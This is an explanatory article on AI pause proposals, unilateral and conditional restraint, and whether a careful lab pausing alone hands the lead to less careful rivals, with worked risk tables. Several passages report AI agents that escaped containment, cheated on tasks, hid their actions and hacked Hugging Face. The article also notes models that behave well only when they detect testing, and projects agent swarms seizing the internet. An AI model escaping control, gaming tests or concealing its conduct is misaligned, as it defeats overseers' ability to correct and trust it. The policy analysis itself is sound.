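# Unilateral restraint and conditional pause commitments in AI development

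## What a pause is and who would have to make one

A pause in AI development is a halt to a specified part of the work, such as training more capable models, for a set time or until a stated condition is met. People who want one fear that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to make them safe. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for development to slow, and leaders at Google agreed, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin writes that no company wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Some developers go further and argue that a company that stopped alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who the rivals are, how close they are, and what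 the company would stop.

### Why anyone would want one

Developers make models more capable by using more computing power and finding better training methods. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and a more capable model is not automatically better aligned.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for restraint because safety work takes time. In his account, if at some stage there is too little time to make sure that the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity, the work fails and humanity is destroyed. AI systems can do some of the safety research, which helps because human researchers are few and slow, but they need time too. Carlsmith also grants that restraint delays the benefits of AI, can concentrate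 power over the technology in few hands, and can cede ground to authoritarian states.

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Martin, OpenAI had effectively lost control of the agents, which broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

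Carlsmith calls the ability to steer or restrain AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". The earlier essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* introduced it as one of three "security factors". The other two are safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development carries. A company or country can have capability restraint without ever pausing. Carlsmith thinks the case for developing this ability, or "building the brakes", is stronger than the case for using it today.

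The factors depend on one another. A developer that can stop but evaluates risk poorly will not know when to stop, and one that stops without doing any safety research will face the same danger when it starts again. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes "red-lighting", which is halting progress, from "green-lighting", which is approving the next step once it is safe enough. A regime that can only red-light would have to last forever to avoid a bad outcome. Amodei, who opposes a pause, has a similar list. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

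### The developers and the gaps between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. As of December 2026, three American companies clearly qualify: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

Which AI company ranks first depends on the test and can change within weeks. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI was ahead on GDPx, a set of 206 very hard tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported on 26 November that OpenAI's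 newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and the best Gemini model scored 10.9%. When the test came out at the start of that month, Anthropic had the top score, 12%.

Google is somewhat behind. In October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, equal to Claude Fable 5.1, which was then less than two months old. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that this was the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored 155 in Epoch AI's data, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 158.

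The developers of open-weight models are behind these companies. They publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, from Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by how long ago a closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

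Other measurements give larger gaps. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that in the spring CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 about level with GPT-5, a model eight months older, although DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly on par with current American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says American leaders took comfort in estimates of six to twelve months until Kimi K3 arrived in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months in general capability but six to seven months in cybersecurity. Three to eight months is a fair range, depending on the model and the skill.

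The lead that matters for a pause is the time a developer could stand still before its nearest rival caught up. The figures above are only a rough guide to it. They compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also come from a period when the leaders were still advancing. Followers learn from the leaders, partly by training on the outputs of stronger models, so they might slow down if they had nothing new to copy. Computing power is also unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

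Still, the figures suggest who would have to take part. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI could catch up within weeks, if it hasn't already. If all the leading American companies stopped, the best models in the world would stay at roughly their current level for some months. A much longer pause would probably also need the Chinese developers and American companies outside the leading group.

### What a pause could stop

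A frontier training run occupies a large number of chips for weeks or months. A company that halts its runs gives up its next model, and perhaps its place among the leading developers, but it keeps the chips and can use them to serve customers with its existing models. That extra capacity can be valuable. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Training can also be delayed without stopping altogether. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Amodei had disclosed a delay at Anthropic.

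Halting all capability research would go further. Much of this research aims to get more out of the same chips. A company that stops only its training runs can continue this research, and when the pause ends it can put months of accumulated ideas into one model. People in the field call this unused progress an "overhang". A halt to research would limit the overhang, but the company would have to pay researchers to do something else or lose them to a rival. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that the research had stopped. Carlsmith points out that large-scale AI depends on chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments can watch, while algorithmic research is much harder to monitor.

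A company could instead train a new model and keep its own researchers from using it. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. The company's research would slow, but its customers need not notice any change. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

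A developer that holds back a public release loses sales immediately but can continue all its other work, including using the model to build the next one. Holding back the release keeps a dangerous model from customers who might misuse it, but does little about a model that escapes the developer's control before release. The timing of a release matters more for open-weight developers, because once other people have copies of the model, the developer can't take them back by pausing later.

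Investors make all of these harder to carry out. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

### Pausing and pacing

Those leaders mostly called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting development. In his September essay, Amodei asks for a slowdown large enough for risk prevention to keep up, and says that progress will still seem fast. In the November sequel, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026) quotes that passage and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause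 on AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to allow time for negotiations with China.

Martin attributes the preference for pacing to a fatalism common in the industry, which holds that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible, so an indefinite pause is impractical. That may be right, but it is an argument only against indefinite pauses. A six-month halt, or a halt until a particular safety test exists, does not require anyone to prevent the technology forever.

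Häggström objects that pacing may not be enough. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In his comparison, Amodei proposes slowing to 50, but the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström revised the 50 to 85. The comparison works if the driver gets no warning before the edge. If developers can detect danger as it approaches, slowing down gives them more time to notice it and react. The disagreement over pacing is therefore partly about risk evaluation and how far to trust existing tests.

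In practice, a pause and a slowdown can overlap. The 14-day wait is a pause because it halts one activity for a fixed time, but it slows Anthropic's research as a whole only slightly, if at all. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

### Four ways to arrange restraint

Suppose a company, Oxbow, has the most capable model in the world. Its nearest rival, Pell, is in the same country and three months behind. A third company, Sorrel, is abroad and six months behind. Oxbow's managers are about to train a new model and doubt that they can control it.

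Oxbow could pause unilaterally, which is attractive because nobody else has to agree. Carlsmith divides unilateral pauses into two kinds. In "burning a lead", Oxbow stops for three months, spends them on safety research and resumes as Pell draws level. In "dropping out of the race", it stays stopped while Pell goes past. Oxbow might drop out because it refuses to be the company that causes a catastrophe, even if another company will cause one anyway, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on everyone else. But burning a lead gives Oxbow only as much time as it is ahead, and after dropping out it has no say over the risks that Pell and Sorrel go on taking.

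Oxbow could instead make a reciprocal commitment, which is a promise to pause if named others also pause. It might announce that it will halt all training runs above a certain size within 30 days of Pell and Sorrel agreeing to do the same, and will stay halted for as long as they do. If they refuse, Oxbow has lost very little. If they accept, it needs verification, a way to check from outside that they have stopped. If each of the three waits for the other two, none of them pauses.

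An if-then commitment is triggered by what a developer's own model can do, whatever rivals do. Oxbow might promise that if tests show its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it will stop training until it has safeguards that prevent this. The trigger is usually a test for a dangerous capability. Part of the appeal, according to a speaker in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, is that arguments about AI policy tend to come down to differing hunches about how fast AI will progress, and a promise tied to a specific danger gives people something more definite to discuss. Two managers who disagree about whether the danger is one year off or ten can sign the same promise. But the promise is only as good as the tests, and Oxbow may weaken it with a competitor exception, a clause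 that lets a developer relax its own commitment when rivals do not keep a similar one.

Finally, Oxbow's government could pass a law forbidding any company to train a model above some level of capability until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. Oxbow and Pell would then have to stop at the same time, so neither would gain on the other. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about this route. He argues that states exist partly to solve coordination problems between private companies, and that a company risking everyone's life should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those nuclear power stations and airliners require now. Such a law could take the if-then form, taking effect only when a model fails a test. It would not bind Sorrel unless Sorrel's government passed one too.

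## The argument that pausing alone hands the lead to careless rivals

Until a law or an agreement binds Oxbow and Pell together, Oxbow's managers must decide for themselves whether to train a model that they doubt they can control. They could simply refuse. Many people who take the danger seriously think that refusing would make a catastrophe more likely. Their argument has four premises:

1. If one careful developer stops, its rivals carry on at about the same speed.
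2. The rivals are less careful.
3. It matters who arrives first, because a careful leader would use its lead for safety.
4. Stopping would not lead rivals to stop or governments to act.

The conclusion is that a careful developer that stops alone raises the total risk.

Arriving first means building the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its developer loses control of it or someone misuses it. People who make the argument already accept that such a system is dangerous, and they may also want all the companies to stop together.

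The first two premises concern how AI companies behave now, and there is some evidence on both. The next section covers what a careful developer would do with its lead (premise 3), and the section after that covers its influence on rivals and governments (premise 4).

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped a 2023 promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee proper safeguards. According to Futurism, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

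Kaplan's remark is weaker than the full argument. Even if a pause helped nobody, it might do no harm, and a company could still choose one because it did not want to build the dangerous thing itself. Anthropic goes further in the document it was revising, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer pauses while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic kept the passage when it revised the policy again in July.

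GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the change, describes the reasoning as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slows down to add safeguards while others do not falls behind and may leave less responsible companies in the lead. Anthropic says it would then also lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

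The argument came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cited unnamed experts who said that a company slowing down alone "would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals". The experts thought the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

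In November the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", whose supporters want AI companies to stop now, whether or not anyone joins them. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander and added an economic reason. Safety costs money, because a company has to pay for monitoring during training and accept delays when something looks risky. Decker thinks only a company with a lead and some market power can afford this, and argues that if the leading companies paused, "the trailing companies would catch up" and take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that the views in it are independent.

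In 2023, some opponents of a pause made a similar case about countries. They argued that if a few Western governments halted AI development, the researchers who cared least about safety would move to laboratories elsewhere, and other governments would spend heavily to get ahead while they could.

### The argument in numbers

An example with made-up figures shows how the premises combine. Leaving Sorrel aside, suppose that Oxbow is careful and Pell is not. The risk of a catastrophe is 10% if Oxbow arrives first and 30% if Pell does. While both companies race, Oxbow has a 60% chance of arriving first. If Oxbow pauses, its chance drops to 20% rather than zero, because Pell could run into trouble and Oxbow could restart.

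| What happens | Oxbow first | Pell first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxbow races | 60% | 40% | 18% |
| Oxbow pauses and Pell keeps its speed | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| Oxbow pauses and the whole field slows, cutting both risks by a third | 20% | 80% | about 17% |

The total risk is each company's chance of arriving first multiplied by the risk if it does, added across the two companies. When Oxbow races, the total is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. When Oxbow pauses, the total is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. The pause adds 8 percentage points because it shifts 40 points of probability from Oxbow to Pell, and the risk is 20 points higher if Pell arrives first (0.4 × 20 = 8).

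So far, the example has assumed that Pell's speed doesn't depend on Oxbow. If Pell has instead been learning from Oxbow's work, and the whole field slows down when Oxbow stops, then whoever arrives first will arrive later, with more safety research to draw on. If the extra time cuts both risks by a third, to about 7% and 20%, the total risk is about 17%. Pausing is then slightly safer than racing, even though Pell will probably arrive first.

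The break-even point is a cut of about 31%, because 18 is 31% less than 26. Whether a slowdown could achieve that depends on how much safety researchers can do with the extra time. Amodei wrote in September that even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Both could be right, since cutting a risk by a third is much easier than making it very small.

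The length of the pause matters too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, the company's staff work on alignment and products during the pause, and the company resumes training if nobody follows its example. Suppose a pause like this lowers Oxbow's chance of arriving first only from 60% to 50%. The total risk is then 20%, and Oxbow breaks even if the field slows down just enough to cut both risks by a tenth.

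### Would rivals keep their speed?

A leader can speed up its rivals without meaning to. When it shows that a new training method works, other companies can stop using chips on methods that don't, and they save even more if it publishes the details. When Amodei explains why he helped found Anthropic, he relies on other companies being able to adopt its safety techniques once it has published them. They can adopt techniques for making models more capable in the same way.

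Training on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, helps a developer catch up but does little to help it get ahead, because the new model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do. If Sorrel had been relying on Oxbow's models, it might continue at full speed until it had nearly caught up, and then slow down.

A leader's decisions may also affect how much money its rivals can raise. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that only Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and growing investment drive AI progress, and that this investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the general mood of the market. wolajacy opposes a general pause because the money might not come back afterwards. But if investment is that fragile, there is also reason to doubt premise 1, because a leading company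 could frighten investors across the industry by announcing that its next model was too dangerous to train.

The fall in AI stocks after the September calls for a slowdown supports the same conclusion. But the companies' leaders were asking the whole industry to slow down, and investors might react differently to one company pausing alone. If they believed the danger was common to all AI companies, they might expect new laws and invest less in all of them. If they thought the company had lost its nerve, they might move their money to its rivals, and its customers would probably switch to those rivals too. The rivals would then have more to spend on chips and could speed up.

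The most useful testimony on premise 1 comes from Amodei, whose company has an interest in the premise being true. In his November essay, he describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and puts pressure on other companies to match them. He writes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and concedes that Anthropic has handled it imperfectly. If a company speeds up the field by being ahead, it should slow the field at least a little by falling back.

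The same idea appears in the dispute over SURA. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists "racing burns valuable time" among the assumptions that Alexander attributes to people who want companies to stop alone. On that view, each advance uses up some of the time left for safety research, so a careful company that races to stay ahead of careless ones leaves less time for all of them, including itself.

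How much one company's pause would slow the others depends on how many companies share the lead. If Anthropic stopped now, Google, Moonshot and DeepSeek could go on learning from OpenAI, which is about level with Anthropic. A pause would slow the others more if the company that stopped were a year ahead of everyone else and the rest relied on its discoveries.

In the summer of 2026, American export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. Nolan reports that government officials then judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to have similar capabilities and forced OpenAI to delay its full release. The two companies had reached roughly the same level at roughly the same time, which suggests that either could have continued frontier development if the other had stopped. This is weak evidence about a pause, because the restrictions kept customers away from Anthropic's models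 without stopping its research, and OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5.6 beforehand.

Recursive self-improvement probably makes the leading companies less dependent on one another. Amodei attributes the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he says is starting to happen across the industry. A company whose own models do much of its research needs fewer ideas from its rivals. This is less true of a company several months behind, because its models are weaker researchers and it has more to gain from copying.

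The effect of a pause also depends on what the leader stops. Lifland and colleagues have modelled some of the steps that Anthropic has announced or recommended. They estimate that delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would have a larger effect if it stayed in force while AI was taking over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei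 would like to have.

A company that wanted to slow the whole field would therefore have to stop much more than one training run, and some rivals could still make progress without it. For now, premise 1 is close to true if Anthropic or OpenAI pauses alone. The field might slow a little, but probably not enough to cut the risk by a third. The premise is much more doubtful if all the leading companies stop together, because the followers would soon run out of better models to copy.

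### Are the rivals less careful?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of the companies' safety practices. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. The indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which concerns the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity as a whole.

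No company did well in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

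Premise 2 looks right if the rival is xAI or DeepSeek. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But OpenAI is most likely to take the lead from Anthropic, and their scores differ by only 0.38 points. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about five times as large. OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers.

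People who worry about careless rivals often have China in mind, but the index's rankings do not split neatly by country. Meta came fourth, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, placed above xAI. Neither of the two has published a full safety framework, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation, but precautions required by law still count as precautions. Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese open-weight model, was not among the nine companies rated.

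These grades are only a rough guide to risk. As eWeek points out, they do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. A company that publishes little will tend to score badly even if it is careful in private. The Future of Life Institute has also campaigned for a pause, which may make it a harsh grader, though harshness would lower every company's grade more than it would change the order. Anthropic may be the best of the nine companies and still not be careful enough, since in existential safety, the area closest to the argument, no company got more than a C-, and most got a D or worse.

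The index covers events only up to 3 June, so it omits the Hugging Face break-in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased research system, got onto the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered Hugging Face's systems with the help of stolen credentials. Nolan reports that Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI later deactivated the research system.

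Amodei declined to cite the break-in as evidence that Anthropic's closest rival is less careful. He wrote that it would be a mistake to see it as the failure of one company, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Some of the difference between the two companies may be luck.

Jacob Coxon is one of the few researchers who have worked at both companies, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Coxon resigned publicly on 8 September, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". This is only one person's judgement, but premise 2 requires a real difference between the companies, and Coxon criticised both.

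The careful companies have also become less strict. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of these companies now make their pledges depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. A company that relaxes its rules because its rivals are careless becomes more like them, so it matters less which of them is ahead.

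In the example, the case for racing depends heavily on how much riskier Pell is than Oxbow. The next table keeps Oxbow's risk at 10% and its chances of arriving first at 60% and 20%, and varies only the risk if Pell arrives first. The last column shows how much both risks must fall for pausing to be as safe as racing.

| Risk if Pell is first | Total if Oxbow races | Total if Oxbow pauses | Break-even cut |
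|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 26% | 31% |
| 20% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| 15% | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| 12% | 10.8% | 11.6% | 7% |

If Pell is nearly as careful as Oxbow, even a modest slowdown of the field justifies the pause. Oxbow therefore needs an honest estimate of how much more careful it is than Pell, but it is badly placed to make one. Its managers know their own good intentions, see mostly Pell's mistakes, and have money at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but a company in that position has good commercial reasons to think the world is safer with it in the lead.

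Every other developer can make the same argument. Mowshowitz explains that Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but that he also wants to preserve a fallback called Plan C. In Plan C, companies that care about alignment build as large a lead as they can, use it to make their AI safe, and release that AI just before their rivals catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares this fallback with a post by an American technology entrepreneur. The post is openly domineering, but the two positions are much the same in practice: AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should build it before the bad guys do.

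The essay uses one of Alexander's own ideas against this plan. Years earlier, Alexander had called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both. Racing to build AI first is also symmetric, since a careless company can race just as hard as a careful one, and its managers may be just as sincere.

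This means that a company's opinion of its own safety is very weak evidence, and that outside comparisons should count for more. Premise 2 could still be true, since one company may really be safer than another even if its rivals claim the same.

Suppose that Oxbow and Pell each believe the risk is 10% if they arrive first and 30% if the other does, so both race. If the true figure is 20% for either company, the risk is the same whoever wins. Any slowdown that gave safety researchers more time would be an improvement, but neither company would be willing to start one.

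Even if the companies were all honest and accepted the order in the index, the problem would not entirely go away. Every company except Mistral, in last place, could still truthfully say that another was less careful. Google DeepMind could say this of Meta, and Meta could say it of xAI. A company using the argument therefore has to show that the rival likely to overtake it is less careful, not just that a less careful company exists.

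For Anthropic, that rival is OpenAI, whose score is only a little lower, so a pause by Anthropic alone would probably reduce safety less than the 10% and 30% in the example imply. In Decker's case, all the leading companies pause, so the companies catching up would include xAI and DeepSeek, which failed the index. That would make premise 2 much stronger, but it would weaken premise 1, because those companies would have further to go and nobody ahead of them to copy.

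## Whether a careful developer's lead makes the outcome safer

Oxbow's lead over Pell makes a catastrophe less likely only if Oxbow uses it well. Premise 3 is that it would. The risks of 10% for Oxbow and 30% for Pell were plausible partly because Oxbow would have time for precautions that Pell would skip. If Oxbow had to build the dangerous system almost as hurriedly as Pell, its risk might be 25%. The total risk would then be 27% if Oxbow raced (0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 30%) and 29% if it paused (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 30%). Pausing would be as safe as racing if it slowed the field enough to cut each developer's risk by about 7% in relative terms.

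### What the leader would do

The usual plan for a careful leader has five steps:

1. Build as long a lead as possible.
2. Watch for signs that models are about to become dangerous.
3. Stop making them more capable just before that point.
4. Spend the lead on alignment research, using the most advanced models both as subjects and as assistants.
5. Use the results to build a safe and more powerful AI, and release it shortly before a rival could release an unsafe one.

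The release alone would not stop Pell from finishing its own unsafe AI a week later. Oxbow's AI would have to protect people from Pell's, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in computer networks that Pell's AI could attack. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for this kind of defence.

In 2023, Scott Alexander described an early version of the plan, called a "surgical pause". The leading side would pause right before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and the pause would be slightly shorter than its lead. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West should then pause for 1.9999 years, which gives its researchers almost all the available time and still lets it finish first.

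The length of this pause depends on how far behind China is, not on how long the safety work takes. Some readers objected at the time that if nobody knows how to make the AI safe, the pause should last until somebody does.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would also prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. His fallback, Plan C, is in effect a surgical pause by several companies. Those that take alignment seriously would stop together for the length of their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't, and would spend the time on alignment research with models on the brink of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world cannot arrange a global pause in time.

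Pooling the lead helps because the companies in the group no longer have to worry about overtaking each other. If Oxbow stops alone, it has three months before Pell catches up. If Pell joins, they have six months before Sorrel reaches Oxbow's level. Similarly, Anthropic could extend a lead of weeks to several months by stopping together with OpenAI and Google, if the three could trust one another and competition law allowed it.

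CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is already following a plan like this. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use up its lead, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI.

Amodei's "race to the top" uses a lead to influence other companies, and he denies that Anthropic is hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this also works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in front, so Anthropic could fall back somewhat and keep part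 of its influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If that is right, rivals could match those standards and still be unsafe.

To use its lead for research, a developer must know roughly how long the lead is, notice the danger before reaching it, stop despite the pressure to continue, and get enough useful work done before its rivals catch up.

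### How long the lead is

A company knows what its own unreleased models can do but has to guess at its rivals'. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the November essay, where Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than one month of lead that it could give up.

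A developer that is unsure how far ahead it is can't count on its whole estimated lead. Suppose Oxbow thinks it is 13 weeks ahead of Pell but could be wrong by four weeks in either direction. To be fairly sure of finishing first, it has to plan on a lead of only nine weeks. If it then needs four weeks to test its final model, and Pell would skip the tests, Oxbow has five weeks left for research.

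Theft could remove the lead altogether. During a surgical pause, Oxbow would have the most capable model in the world, and Pell or a foreign intelligence service could catch up in a day by copying the weights. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously, since Amodei gives better security for its model weights as one of the two main reasons for the recent delay in training.

Pooling makes the lead longer but no easier to measure. The companies in the group can share their records, but they still have to guess how far everyone outside it has progressed. They also have to decide who belongs in the group. If Oxbow leaves Pell out because it doubts Pell's commitment to safety, the lead shrinks back to three months.

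### Stopping at the right moment

Alexander acknowledged in 2023 that developers might not know when they were on the verge of dangerous AI. Supporters of the surgical pause suggested erring on the side of caution, but stopping early also has a drawback.

Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The six-month range in his estimate is longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI has been at any recent point.

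Suppose Oxbow has the same window in mind and thinks every date in it equally likely. If it stopped after six months, at the start of the window, it would certainly be in time, but on average its models would still be three months of progress short of the danger. Pell would draw level three months later, and the two companies would race through the most dangerous stretch with no lead left. If Oxbow stopped after nine months instead, its research would be more relevant, but there would be a 50% chance that it had already built a dangerous model. With a three-month lead, Oxbow therefore has to choose between wasting much of the lead and running a large risk of stopping too late. A longer lead would make the early stop less wasteful.

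The plan also relies on gradual progress. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander says he is assuming a slow takeoff, meaning about a year in which jumps as large as those between successive numbered GPT models take months, before any period in which they take days. Jumps that take months would let Oxbow test each model thoroughly before starting on the next, but if they take days, Oxbow could pass the danger point between two rounds of tests. Recursive self-improvement makes rapid jumps more likely.

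Even good tests are unlikely to give clear evidence. A model might help with a dangerous task in one test and fail in the next, or behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Irving argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence that requires them to reason about what their competitors will do. He is criticising conditional pauses, but Plan C has the same weakness. Oxbow would have to decide that a model which seems to work well is nearly dangerous, while also estimating how long its lead allows it to wait.

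Its managers would also be under more pressure than ever to continue. The next model would be the company's most valuable product yet. They would have spent years telling staff and investors that Pell must not arrive first. The argument that persuaded them to race would also count against pausing, because every week of the pause would bring Pell closer. Since nobody could be sure of the lead, somebody could always argue that it had already run out.

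Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. A company that doubted its own motives might find it easier to stop, because it would not assume that its success was good for the world.

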